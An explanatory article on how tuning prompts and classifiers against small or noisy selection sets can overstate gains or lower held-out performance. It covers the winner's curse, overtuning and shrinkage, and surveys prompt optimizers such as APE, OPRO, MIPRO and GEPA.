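# Over-optimizing against a sparse or noisy objective: when optimization helps and when it harms held-out performance

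## Tuning a prompt or classifier against a small or noisy score

A prompt is the written instruction a developer gives to a language model. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as harmful and harmless requests. It can be a model with its own numerical weights, or a general-purpose language model with a prompt that describes the categories. To improve a prompt or classifier, developers change the wording, a setting or the weights, measure the result on examples with known answers, and keep whatever scores best. In recent years researchers have automated this cycle for prompts too. One language model rewrites another's instructions, and software runs hundreds or thousands of trials without anyone reading the wording in between.

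The score used to tune a prompt or classifier is a proxy for its performance on future inputs, which can't be measured directly. The two stay close when there are many examples and the grading is reliable. With only twenty examples, or a grader who grades the same answer inconsistently, a change can raise the score while leaving performance on future inputs the same or making it worse.

Prompt optimization has produced both large improvements and apparent losses in published tests. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) compared several prompt optimizers on six tasks. The paper's own optimizer raised a small open model's test accuracy from 42.3% to 62.3% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. An older optimizer, MIPROv2, lowered the same model's accuracy from 27.3% to 20.0% on AIME-2025, a mathematics contest. The contest has only 30 problems,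 so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### One round of the loop

Suppose a language model screens the requests that reach a chat service and marks each one harmful or harmless. Its developer begins with a one-sentence prompt, the starting point for measuring later gains and losses. The developer runs it on some requests with known labels and collects the mistakes, such as a request for a phishing email marked harmless and a nurse's question about overdoses marked harmful. The developer then gives the prompt and these mistakes to a language model, which writes several revised prompts, called candidates. One might add a sentence about deceptive emails, another a sentence about medical questions.

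Software then runs each candidate on a list of requests, the selection set, and counts the correct answers. The best candidate replaces the incumbent (the version currently kept) if it scores higher. The cycle then repeats, starting from the new version's failures, until the budget for model calls runs out. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, ran much the same procedure on six benchmarks. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini both to answer the questions and to rewrite the prompt, and stopped after three rounds.

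Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, put the keep-or-discard step into a formula. Give each version a mark of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a selection set of n items,

measured gain = (candidate's total marks − incumbent's total marks) / n.

Items that both versions get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. The formula estimates the true gain, which is the same difference averaged over the whole population the items came from. Under greedy acceptance, the loop keeps the best-scoring candidate whenever its measured gain is above zero. In Hu and Tang's runs, a model wrote four candidates per round for 20 rounds, so the loop compared 80 candidates on a selection set that could be as small as 16 items. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

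### Four prompt optimizers

Optimizers differ in what the rewriting model gets to see and in how many measurements a candidate has to survive.

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduces Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which generates instructions and ranks them. A language model reads a few input-output pairs and writes a batch of instructions that might have produced those outputs. APE scores the batch on a small random subset of the training examples, drops the low scorers, tests the rest on new subsets, and returns the instruction with the best score on the full training data. It does not use the examples an instruction fails on to write better instructions. Zhou and colleagues also tried further rounds, in which the model wrote variations on the best instructions so far, but the top instruction tended to stay the same, and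 APE runs a single round by default.

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), in which a language model writes new instructions based on the scores of earlier ones. At each step in the experiments, the model is shown the best 20 instructions so far, each with its accuracy, plus three example problems. It writes eight new instructions, which software scores and adds to the history. A default run of 200 steps can therefore test up to 1,600 instructions. Yang and colleagues also tried showing the model questions it had got wrong, with similar results. The optimizer needs a score because the wording of an instruction is a poor guide to how well it works. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one model scored 71.8% with "Let's think step by step" and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together", but only 49.4%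 with an instruction that combined the two.

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is the closest match to the invented classifier's loop. It takes a prompt from a pool, runs it on a minibatch (a few training examples drawn at random) and records the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any comments from the grader. A language model reads this record and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt beats its parent on that minibatch, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on a separate validation set. GEPA draws the next parent from the prompts that hold the best score on at least one validation item, with better odds for prompts that lead on more items, because Agrawal and colleagues found that a search which always rewrites the current best prompt soon stops finding improvements. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest validation average.

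MIPROv2 writes its candidate instructions first, then uses scores to choose among them but not to rewrite them. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) describes the underlying method, MIPRO. A language model writes a fixed set of instructions, and the software collects worked examples from runs that succeeded. A Bayesian search then looks for the best combination of instructions and examples, using a statistical model of the scores so far to predict which untested combinations are worth trying next. Each trial uses a small random batch, so its score is noisy. At intervals the search rescores the leading combinations on all the training examples, and it returns the one with the best full score.

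### The same loop for a classifier's settings and weights

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues took their search algorithm from Optuna, a software package for tuning the settings (hyperparameters) of ordinary machine-learning models. Optuna handles a choice among ten instructions like a choice among ten learning rates. A classifier's hyperparameters include how heavily training penalizes large weights, how deep a decision tree may grow, and how suspicious a request must look before the classifier flags it. Each combination of settings is a candidate. The search tries candidates one at a time, training a classifier with each where the settings affect training, then measures the results on a selection set and keeps the best candidate.

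When training changes a model's weights, proposed changes come much faster and most are never tested. Each step calculates a small change to the weights that would reduce the errors on a batch of examples, then applies it without checking whether performance on other data improved. To choose the best version, engineers save copies of the model at intervals, score each on data outside the training set, and keep the highest scorer. Reinforcement learning follows the same pattern but uses a reward instead of a known answer. The model attempts a task, a program or another model grades the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely.

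### Feedback examples, selection set and held-out set

Data can play three roles in tuning. Feedback examples shape the next candidate through the failures they reveal, the answers they contain, or the errors that training corrects. Scores on the selection set determine which candidate to keep. The held-out set serves only to measure the result, and an item stops being held-out once someone uses its score to choose between versions.

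The invented classifier shows why the roles should stay separate. Suppose the rewriting model responds to the nurse's question by adding the line "Questions from nurses about overdoses are harmless." If the same question is in the selection set, the candidate gains a point there because the rewriting model had already seen the answer. The new line may not help with other medical questions, and attackers could easily exploit it by claiming to be nurses.

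Many papers nonetheless use one set for both optimization and selection, usually to save data or model calls. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single slice of 10 to 30 items both to find failures and to choose among candidates. It targets a budget of 250 model calls per run. At that budget, GEPA returned the starting prompt unchanged in 86% of runs, because its first validation pass alone can use several hundred calls. Yang and colleagues went without a separate selection set after a trial in which accuracy on validation items rose and fell together with accuracy on the optimizing items. This supports ranking candidates on the optimizing data, but it does not make their scores accurate. Yang and colleagues also report that optimizing-set accuracy was often 5 to 20 points above test accuracy.

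| Work | Feedback examples | Selection set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, APE | training pairs | the same training data | separate test set |
| Yang and colleagues, OPRO on GSM8K | three training examples per step | 3.5% of the training set, about 260 items | 1,319 test items |
| Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, MIPRO | 500 training examples | the same 500 | up to 2,000 test items |
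| Agrawal and colleagues, GEPA | training split | validation split | test split |
| Liu and colleagues, BudgetAPO | 10 to 30 items | the same items | separate test pool |
| Krazius and colleagues | 50 to 150 items | another 50 to 150 | 200 items per task |
| Hu and Tang, main study | 256 items | 16, 64 or 256 items | 600 items per task |

Hu and Tang separated the roles only after their first experiments, in which the failures shown to the rewriting model came from the selection set. A larger selection set therefore also gave the model more varied mistakes to learn from, so they couldn't tell whether selecting on more examples or seeing more varied mistakes had helped.

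A set's name doesn't reliably show its role, so readers have to check how the run used each set. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), a test of the method with smaller models, calls a 3.5% sample of the GSM8K training examples a validation set. Yang and colleagues drew a sample of the same size from the same source and called the scores on it training accuracy.

### Sparse scores and noisy scores

A score is sparse when it depends on only a few informative items or events. The simplest case is a short test set, but a long one can be sparse too. A test set of a thousand requests, eight of them harmful, gives a good estimate of how often a classifier flags harmless requests but a very poor estimate of how often it misses harmful ones, because catching one more raises the catch rate by 12.5 percentage points. Rare successes also make a score sparse. If a model solves one task in two hundred, nearly every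 attempt scores zero, so two versions of the model score about the same even when one is closer to a solution.

Agrawal and colleagues call the rewards in reinforcement learning sparse, in a related sense of the word. A long attempt at a programming task ends in a single number, and if the code does not compile, that number is zero whatever the cause. GEPA also gives the rewriting model the compiler's error message, which provides far more information for writing a candidate, but it still chooses among candidates by their scores alone.

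A noisy score varies although true performance has not changed. The variation has several sources, and they call for different remedies.

- Item sampling. Another draw of twenty requests would have given another score. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, Liu and colleagues put the standard error of a 10-item score, the typical distance between measured and true accuracy, at about 15 points. Running the same ten items again does not reveal this error.
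- Random outputs. Language models usually pick each word partly by chance, so one prompt can get an item right today and wrong tomorrow. Liu and colleagues scored a single sampled reply per item. Yang and colleagues switched the sampling off, which removes most of this variation, though Hu and Tang note that their model outputs were not exactly reproducible even with fixed scoring rules.
- Grader inconsistency. A person or a model who grades free-text answers may judge the same answer differently on a second reading.
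- Label errors. A wrong label gives the same wrong mark on every run, so repetition does not expose it. Scattered errors blur the comparison between two versions. Errors with a pattern favour whichever version shares the mistake, and a larger set with the same pattern does not help.

Sparse and noisy scores often occur together, but a score can be one without the other. A score from twenty requests with fixed outputs and an exact-match grader is sparse, even though it is identical on every run. With ten thousand requests and a careless but unbiased grader, individual marks are unreliable but their average is fairly steady.

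### From 14 to 17 correct out of 20

In this invented example, the classifier's selection set holds 20 requests. The starting prompt gets 14 right (70%). After several rounds, the incumbent gets 17 right (85%), and the log records a 15-point improvement. The developer also set aside 600 requests that the loop never used. On those, the starting prompt scores 71% and the final prompt 69%.

With 20 items, each one is worth 5 points, so the 15-point gain is a net gain of three correct answers. The new prompt may have fixed three mistakes and introduced none, or fixed six and introduced three, and the score would be the same. On the 600 held-out requests, the drop from 71% to 69% means 12 fewer correct answers. This drop is also an estimate, since Hu and Tang give a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points for comparisons on 600 held-out items.

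Real runs have produced similar numbers. Hu and Tang started with an instruction that already worked well and optimized it using the small open model Qwen3.5-4B and 16 selection items. On TREC, a question-classification task, the average gain on the selection set was 12.5 points over four runs, while held-out accuracy fell by 2.2. On Banking77, a set of customer messages to a bank, the selection gain was 14.1 points and held-out accuracy did not change. With 256 selection items, the selection gains shrank to 5.4 points on TREC and 3.3 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy rose by 4.3 and 1.8 points, respectively.

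## An overstated gain is different from a real loss

In Hu and Tang's runs with 16 selection items, the reported gains on Banking77 and TREC were similar. The Banking77 gain was false but harmless, while the new TREC prompt may have been worse than the one it replaced. The selection scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these outcomes.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines the two problems separately. Though written for hyperparameters, the definitions fit any search that keeps its best-scoring candidate.

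### Definitions

The formulas use error rates, so lower is better. A candidate's validation error is its error on the selection set. Its true error is its average error on unlimited new data, which researchers estimate with a held-out test set. The starting point counts as the first incumbent.

validation-test gap = incumbent's true error − incumbent's validation error

Schneider and colleagues call this gap meta-overfitting. It measures how much a version's score on the selection set exceeds its held-out performance, but not whether another version would have been better. The selection set overstates the gain from a run by the gap at the end minus the gap at the start.

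overtuning = incumbent's true error − lowest true error of any incumbent so far

Overtuning is the performance lost by continuing to search after the run already had a better version. It is never negative, because the comparison includes the current incumbent.

relative overtuning = overtuning / (starting point's true error − lowest true error of any incumbent so far)

The denominator is the largest true improvement the run held at any moment. A value of 0.1 means that the search later gave back a tenth of that improvement, and a value of 1 means that it gave back all of it. Above 1, the final version is worse than the starting point, as a rearranged formula shows:

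final true gain = (1 − relative overtuning) × largest true gain held during the run

test regret = incumbent's true error − lowest true error of any candidate tried so far

Test regret also counts good candidates that the search tried and rejected, so it is at least as large as overtuning. Schneider and colleagues also define a stricter version that compares the incumbent with the best configuration in the whole search space, but it is rarely possible to compute.

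### Two runs with similar gaps

In these invented runs, the starting point has a true error of 0.20 and a validation error of 0.20.

| | Starting point | Second incumbent | Final incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, validation error | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Run A, true error | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Run B, validation error | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Run B, true error | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Run A ends with a gap of 0.12. Its second incumbent had a true error of 0.15, so overtuning is 0.22 − 0.15 = 0.07. The largest true gain during the run was 0.05, so relative overtuning is 0.07 / 0.05 = 1.4. The true error ends 0.02 higher than it started, although the logged error fell by 0.10.

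Run B ends with a gap of 0.10, which is nearly as large. Its log shows a gain of 0.15, but the true gain is 0.05, so two thirds of the logged gain is false. Yet each incumbent was truly better than the one before, so overtuning is zero. The developer should keep the final version and report a smaller gain.

Overtuning does not always mean harm. If Run A had ended at a true error of 0.18, overtuning would be 0.03 and relative overtuning 0.6, but the final version would still beat the starting point. Suppose instead that Run A had also tried a candidate with a true error of 0.13 and a validation error of 0.16, just after the second incumbent. The search would have rejected it because the incumbent's validation error was lower, at 0.14. Overtuning would remain 0.07, but test regret would rise to 0.09.

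A tuning method that overtunes can still be better than one that doesn't. Schneider and colleagues compare a method that tries one configuration, with a true error of 0.35, to a method that tries ten and ends at 0.22 after reaching 0.20 earlier in the search. Only the longer search overtunes, but it is the better choice because its final error is lower.

### Why a gap is necessary but not sufficient

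If a run has overtuned, some earlier incumbent has a lower true error than the current one. The current incumbent's validation error must be at least as low as the earlier one's, or it would not have replaced it. At least one of the two must therefore have a gap between its validation error and its true error, because if neither did, the earlier incumbent would also have the lower validation error.

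A run can lose true performance even when the final version's score is accurate, because the selection set may have underrated an earlier version. Suppose an early version has a validation error of 0.20 but a true error of 0.15, and is replaced by a later version whose validation and true errors are both 0.18. The true error has risen by 0.03, but a developer who checks only whether the final score holds up on new data would miss this loss.

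Run B shows why a gap is not sufficient. Search depends on how the candidates rank, and a gap that is the same for every candidate doesn't change their ranking.

### Earlier accounts of the problem

Researchers described the loss long before Schneider and colleagues gave it a formula. In *Preventing “Overfitting” of Cross-Validation data*, Ng (1997) argued that when the selection data are noisy and there are many candidates, one with a higher validation error can be the better choice. Ng's algorithm, LOOCVCV, estimates how well the best-scoring of n candidates would really perform, for different values of n. It converts the n with the best estimate into a percentile of the validation ranking and picks the candidate at that percentile instead of the top one. In Ng's experiments on one domain, this consistently beat picking the candidate with the lowest validation error. Schneider and colleagues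 add that the method can be too cautious when there is little noise.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured a real loss of performance as it developed during a search. They used artificial data, so they could calculate the true error as well as the validation error. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 points each and tuned a classifier on each one using four-fold cross-validation, which trains on three quarters of the data, scores on the remaining quarter, repeats this for each quarter, and averages the four scores. Average validation error fell throughout the search. Average true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, as the search began to fit chance patterns in the sample.

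Cawley and Talbot also documented overstatement without a loss. Some researchers tune a classifier once on all their data and then estimate its error by cross-validation on the same data. This shortcut produces the same final classifier as tuning afresh inside each fold, but it gave a lower error estimate on all 13 benchmark datasets. On a breast cancer dataset, the estimate was 26.3% with the shortcut and 27.5% without it.

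Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, describe a less visible way to make the same error. Analysts often try several ways to fill in missing values or select input variables, and keep whichever scores best. Many don't recognize this as tuning and don't account for it when they estimate performance, though the option they chose may still be a good one.

### How often tuning runs lose ground

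To measure how common overtuning is, Schneider and colleagues reanalyzed seven public collections of tuning results that report both validation and test scores. Most cover tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet). Six are FCNet, LCBench, PD1, WDTB, TabZilla and TabRepo, and the seventh comes from a 2024 study by Nagler, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer on reshuffling data splits. All the runs in the main analysis used random search or a fixed grid, from which Schneider and colleagues could simulate a random search.

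| Collection | What the searches tuned | Configurations per run | Overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet | neural networks on 4 regression datasets | 62,208 | almost none |
| LCBench | neural networks on 35 classification datasets | 2,000 | minimal |
| PD1 | deep-learning models on 18 tasks | at least 1,300 | minimal |
| WDTB | tree models and neural networks on 45 datasets | about 400 | highest for classification scored by accuracy |
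| TabZilla | many model types on up to 176 classification datasets | about 29 | higher with two classes than with many |
| TabRepo | several model types on 175 datasets | at least 30 | over half of runs, severe in more than 15% |
| Reshuffling study | 4 model types on 10 two-class tasks | 500 | over half of runs, severe in more than 15% |

About 60% of the pooled runs showed no overtuning, and 70% had a relative overtuning below 0.1. About 10% had a value above 1, which Schneider and colleagues call severe. Search length does not explain the differences between collections, since FCNet had by far the longest runs and almost no overtuning.

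### What the 10% figure means

Schneider and colleagues report in their abstract that in about 10% of cases, overtuning led to a configuration worse than the default or the first one tried. That percentage excludes about 38.5% of runs, those whose best incumbent improved test performance by less than 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. They left these runs out because relative overtuning is undefined when no incumbent improves on the starting point, since the denominator is zero, and unstable when the improvement is tiny.

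Some of the excluded runs did no damage because the starting configuration remained the incumbent to the end. In others, a candidate with a better validation score may have replaced a starting point that no later incumbent truly beat. Such a run is harmful by definition, whatever the size of the loss, but the 10% figure does not count it. The severe cases are 10% of the remaining 61.5%, or about 6% of all runs. If every excluded run had also ended below its starting point, the total would be about 45%. The true share is between these two figures, and the published percentages do not narrow the range further.

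"Severe" also describes the direction of the result, not its size. Suppose the error starts at 0.200, falls to 0.198 and ends at 0.201. Relative overtuning is 1.5, but the final error is only a tenth of a percentage point higher than at the start. Schneider and colleagues warn that the ratio can look alarming when there was little to gain.

Differences this small are also hard to measure. The reshuffling study used test sets of 5,000 items. If exactly one of two configurations is right on 5% of those items, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.3 points, three times the cut-off for inclusion. Overtuning is the gap between the final incumbent's test error and the lowest of several measured test errors, so an earlier incumbent that got lucky on the test set can make a run look overtuned.

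The risk also depends on where the search starts. For WDTB and TabZilla, Schneider and colleagues removed the default configurations, so the search begins from a random one. A random start is usually easier to beat than a default that experts chose carefully. A developer who starts from a good default, or from a prompt that already works, may therefore face a higher risk than these collections suggest.

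The 10% figure therefore covers only pooled runs that at some point held a measurably better configuration. About one in ten of those runs finished with a worse test score than it started with. The figure is not the probability that a new tuning project will do harm, which depends on the data, the model and the starting point.

### Conditions that change the risk

The reshuffling study varied several conditions independently, so Schneider and colleagues could estimate the effect of each. They analyzed 14,400 random-search runs with up to 500 configurations each. The smallest datasets had 500 examples for training and selection together, so a single 80/20 split left 100 for selection.

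Using 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds of any overtuning by nearly half and made the remaining overtuning smaller. Compared with a single split, five-fold cross-validation lowered the odds by about a quarter, and repeating it five times with different splits lowered them by nearly 40%. Both changes also reduced the validation-test gap and test regret, so they improved the choice of configuration as well as the accuracy of its score.

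The choice of metric affects the frequency of overtuning differently from its size. Accuracy counts right and wrong answers, while log loss also penalizes a model for being confident and wrong. Runs that optimized log loss overtuned somewhat more often than runs that optimized accuracy, but their relative overtuning was less than half as large. Optimizing ROC AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, roughly doubled the odds of overtuning, but the relative loss was slightly smaller when overtuning occurred.

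Flexible models were more prone to overtuning. The odds were about five times as high for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, as for a simple linear model. Longer searches also raised the odds, but by less and less, and the fitted curve peaks at about three quarters of the 500-configuration budget.

MIPROv2 searches with Bayesian optimization. In a comparison limited to ROC AUC and 250 configurations, two Bayesian optimizers overtuned slightly more often than random search, but by smaller amounts. One of them, HEBO, also had significantly lower test regret. Schneider and colleagues suggest that HEBO's statistical model of the scores may smooth out some of the noise.

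They tested early stopping with a rule from Makarova and colleagues (2022), which ends the search when the largest plausible improvement is smaller than the uncertainty in the score of the best configuration found so far. The rule reduced overtuning in HEBO, but the final configuration was worse on test data than without early stopping nearly as often as it was better, because some searches stopped before they found a real improvement.

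Reshuffling scores each candidate on a fresh split of the data, whereas a normal search uses the same split for all of them. In runs that used ROC AUC and a single split per candidate, reshuffling lowered the odds of overtuning by about 23% and reduced test regret by 0.006, but it also widened the validation-test gap by 0.055. Someone who judged the method by that gap would have rejected it, even though it led to better choices. Across all metrics and splitting methods combined, however, reshuffling slightly increased overtuning.

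Another remedy is to make the final choice on a separate set of examples, but this leaves fewer examples for the search. Lévesque (2018) tuned classifiers on 118 datasets and found that setting those examples aside could make the final result worse.

These estimates come from ten two-class datasets, and Schneider and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. They also modeled each condition's effect as the same regardless of the other conditions. The benefit of more data and repeated cross-validation is the most dependable finding because it appears in every measure they used.

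### Do all candidates overfit equally?

In 2023, Yang and colleagues defended OPRO's lack of a separate selection set. They argued that overfitting does less harm when all candidate instructions overfit to a similar extent, because the instruction that scores best during optimization is then still the best on new data.

The argument is valid if the gaps are equal. Cawley and Talbot make a related point that selecting by a score that is consistently wrong can work better than selecting by one that is right on average but varies widely from sample to sample. A gap that differs between candidates, however, can change which one the search picks. Suppose one prompt has a true error of 0.20 and a gap of 0.10, and another has a true error of 0.22 and a gap of 0.13. Their scores are 0.10 and 0.09, so the search picks the second prompt, even though its true error is higher. This happens whenever the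 worse candidate's gap exceeds the better candidate's gap by more than the difference in their true errors.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) provides the best recent support for the argument. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks to compare choosing hyperparameters on a validation set with choosing them on the test set. Each search tried 30 random configurations. Choosing on the test set inflated the reported accuracy, but on three benchmarks they examined closely, the average inflation was smaller than ordinary variation between runs for 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the two methods gave the same test accuracy in 48% of runs, almost always because they had picked the same configuration. On MRPC, a much smaller set of sentence pairs,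 the test accuracies matched in only 13% of runs. Fregonara and colleagues also report that the ranking of models barely changed when all of them were tuned on the test set.

Cawley and Talbot found the opposite when candidates differed in flexibility. They tuned one classifier with two different kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two examples are. The simple kernel has one scale setting for all input variables, while the flexible kernel has a separate one for each. Since the flexible kernel can reproduce the simple one, its best possible settings can't be worse. But on 8 of 13 datasets, the flexible kernel had a better average selection score and a higher test error. On a heart disease dataset, its selection error was 13% lower, but its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple kernel. The extra settings gave the search more ways to fit chance patterns in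 the sample.

Unequal overfitting can also distort comparisons between methods. Cawley and Talbot examined the common shortcut of tuning on the first five versions of a dataset and reusing the median settings for all the others. On 5 of the 13 datasets, this inflated the results of one type of classifier significantly more than those of another. The inflation was largest where the selection score was least reliable.

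The two papers studied different conditions. Fregonara and colleagues compared models that had all gone through the same search, on datasets of roughly 2,800 to 60,000 examples. Many of Cawley and Talbot's datasets had only a few hundred examples, and the models they compared differed in how many settings the search could adjust. Assuming that all candidates overfit equally is a reasonable approximation when the candidates are similar and there is plenty of data.

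Prompts often fail the first condition. In the harmful-request classifier, the candidate prompt that copied the nurse's question would have a larger gap than one that states a general rule about medical questions, so selecting by score would favour the one that copied the question.

Yang and colleagues' comparison of optimizing and validation accuracy shows that the optimizing score could be used to separate weak instructions from strong ones. The comparison is less informative about the final choice among the top-scoring instructions, whose true accuracies may differ by only a point or two. Their order can reverse if the optimizing score overstates one instruction's accuracy slightly more than another's.

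## Why the best-scoring candidate is overrated, and how keeping it can lower performance

A selection score can overstate a candidate's accuracy even when nothing is wrong with the test. Suppose two prompts are equally accurate, and each one's score is independently either 5 points too high or 5 points too low, with even odds. Each score is unbiased, meaning its errors average zero over many tests. But if a developer keeps the prompt with the higher score, that score is 5 points too high in three cases out of four, and 5 points too low only when both scores are too low. On average, the winner's score is 2.5 points too high.

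Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the same effect in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the chosen option delivers less than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased, and suggested that this may be one reason executives distrust their analysts.

### From unbiased scores to a biased maximum

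Let B be the candidate in a set with the highest true accuracy. In every test, the highest score is at least as high as B's score. B's score averages out to its true accuracy, so the highest score must average at least that much. Since the candidate with the highest score can't be truly better than B, its score is too high on average, unless B has the highest score every time. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (Van Hasselt, 2013) proves this formally without assuming a particular shape for the errors.

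The size of the bias depends on how the estimation errors are distributed. In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options each have a true value of zero. The errors in their estimates are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation, or typical error size, of 1. The highest of the three estimates is, on average, 0.85 standard deviations above its true value. Smith and Winkler call this average gap the expected disappointment.

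The expected disappointment grows slowly with the number of options. It is 1.03 standard deviations for four equal options and 1.77 for sixteen. For thirty it is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on Smith and Winkler's paper. In the harmful-request classifier example, suppose several prompts are all truly 70% accurate and the developer tests each on its own 20 requests. The standard deviation of a score is then about 10 points, so the best of three prompts would look nearly 9 points better than it is, and the best of thirty about 20 points better.

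The bias also shrinks slowly as test items are added. In *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) analyzed models that all face the same validation items, as candidate prompts usually do. When the models are equally good, the bias in the winner's average score shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving the bias takes four times as many items. They also prove that real differences between the models can only reduce the amount by which the top score exceeds the best model's true performance.

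Smith and Winkler calculated how quickly the optimizer's curse shrinks as the true values of three options move apart. An error in their simulation made their first figures wrong, and *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced them. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the corrected expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22.

| Distance between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
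|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 42% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

(All distances and disappointments are in standard deviations of the estimates.)

Disappointment is largest when the options are equally good, which is also when the choice doesn't matter. At a distance of 0.2, the top estimate belongs to an inferior option 58% of the time, but a wrong choice loses at most 0.4, so the average loss is no more than 0.23. At a distance of 1.0, only 27% of choices are wrong, but each loses at least 1, so the average loss is at least 0.27. The average loss is therefore larger at 1.0 than at 0.2, even though the expected disappointment is more than a third smaller.

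### Shrinkage towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate before choosing. An unbiased score is right on average over repeated tests of the same prompt. A developer has only one test and needs to know something else, namely how accurate a prompt with this score is likely to be. The answer depends on how accurate such prompts usually are, which statisticians call a prior. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the score. If both follow normal distributions, the result is

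adjusted estimate = prior mean + share × (score − prior mean)

share = spread² / (spread² + noise²)

The spread is the standard deviation of true accuracy among prompts of this kind, and the noise is the standard deviation of the score's error. The adjustment is called shrinkage because it pulls every score towards the prior mean, and it pulls noisy scores furthest.

Suppose prompts for the classifier average 70% accuracy with a spread of 5 points. Prompt A scores 85% on 20 requests, with noise of about 10 points. Its share is 5² / (5² + 10²) = 0.2, so its adjusted estimate is 70 + 0.2 × 15 = 73%. Prompt B scores 78% on 400 requests, with noise of about 2 points. Its share is 5² / (5² + 2²) ≈ 0.86, so its adjusted estimate is 70 + 0.86 × 8 ≈ 77%. Prompt B is the better choice, although its raw score is 7 points lower.

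If the developer had tested both prompts on the same number of requests, the prompts would have roughly the same share, and shrinkage would not change their order. The developer would choose the same prompt but expect less from it. Shrinkage therefore usually corrects the reported gain more than the choice among candidates, though it can still change whether the developer replaces the incumbent.

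The weak point is the prior. Readers of the essay objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use, and a bad one can make the estimates worse. One common answer is to estimate it from the candidates. If their scores vary more than noise alone would produce, the excess is an estimate of how much the candidates really differ. This is a simple case of hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, places Smith and Winkler's approach in the same family. With only a few candidates, the estimated prior is very uncertain. Some outside knowledge is hard to avoid because, as van Hasselt explains, no formula gives an unbiased estimate of the best option's value in every case.

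### A model of one round

Hu and Tang adapted these results to the loop that rewrites a prompt. In such a loop, what matters is each candidate's gain over the incumbent, and all the candidates in a round face the same incumbent on the same items. Their model splits each measured gain into three parts:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + individual error

The shared error is the same for every candidate in the round. If the incumbent happens to do badly on the selected items, all the candidates look better than they are. The individual error differs between candidates, so it alone affects which one comes first, but both errors affect whether the winner appears to beat the incumbent.

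| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | average true gain of a proposed change, negative if proposals are harmful on average |
| s | spread (standard deviation) of the true gains around μ |
| e_c | typical size of the shared error |
| e_η | typical size of the individual error |
| e | typical size of both errors together, where e² = e_c² + e_η² |
| n | number of selection items |
| v | variance per item of the difference between the candidate's mark and the incumbent's |
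| K | number of candidates in the round |
| κ | average highest value of K draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 |

The total noise is given by e² = v / n. Only discordant items, which one version gets right and the other gets wrong, contribute to v. When the true gain is small, v is close to the proportion of discordant items, so if v is 0.1, the two versions differ on about one item in ten.

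Hu and Tang's first proposition applies shrinkage within a round. Take the winner's lead over the average measured gain of all the candidates. On average, the part of this lead that is real is

real share = s² / (s² + e_η²)

The shared error doesn't appear because it cancels when candidates are compared with one another. The rest of the lead is luck, so the winner's gain over the incumbent is too high by

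expected overstatement = (1 − real share) × κ × √(s² + e_η²)

The square root is the spread of the measured gains within a round, and multiplying it by κ gives the winner's expected lead. With a fresh selection set, the shared error averages zero, so it doesn't add to the expected overstatement.

Suppose a model proposes four candidates whose true gains have a spread of 3 points, v is 0.1, and half of the noise variance is shared, roughly as Hu and Tang found in their runs. With 16 items, the individual error is about 5.6 points and the real share is 22%. The winner's measured gain is on average 6.5 points above the round's average, but only 1.5 points of that lead are real, so the measurement overstates the lead by about 5 points. With 256 items, the individual error falls to 1.4 points and the real share rises to 82%. The winner then leads by 3.4 points on average, of which 2.8 are real.

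### When an overstated gain becomes a loss

Overrating the winner does not by itself lower performance. If every candidate is as good as the incumbent, the winner's apparent gain is entirely noise, but replacing the incumbent does not change performance. If the candidates vary in quality but are on average as good as the incumbent (μ = 0), the better ones win slightly more often than the worse ones. A single round can still make the prompt worse, but over many rounds even a very noisy comparison improves it.

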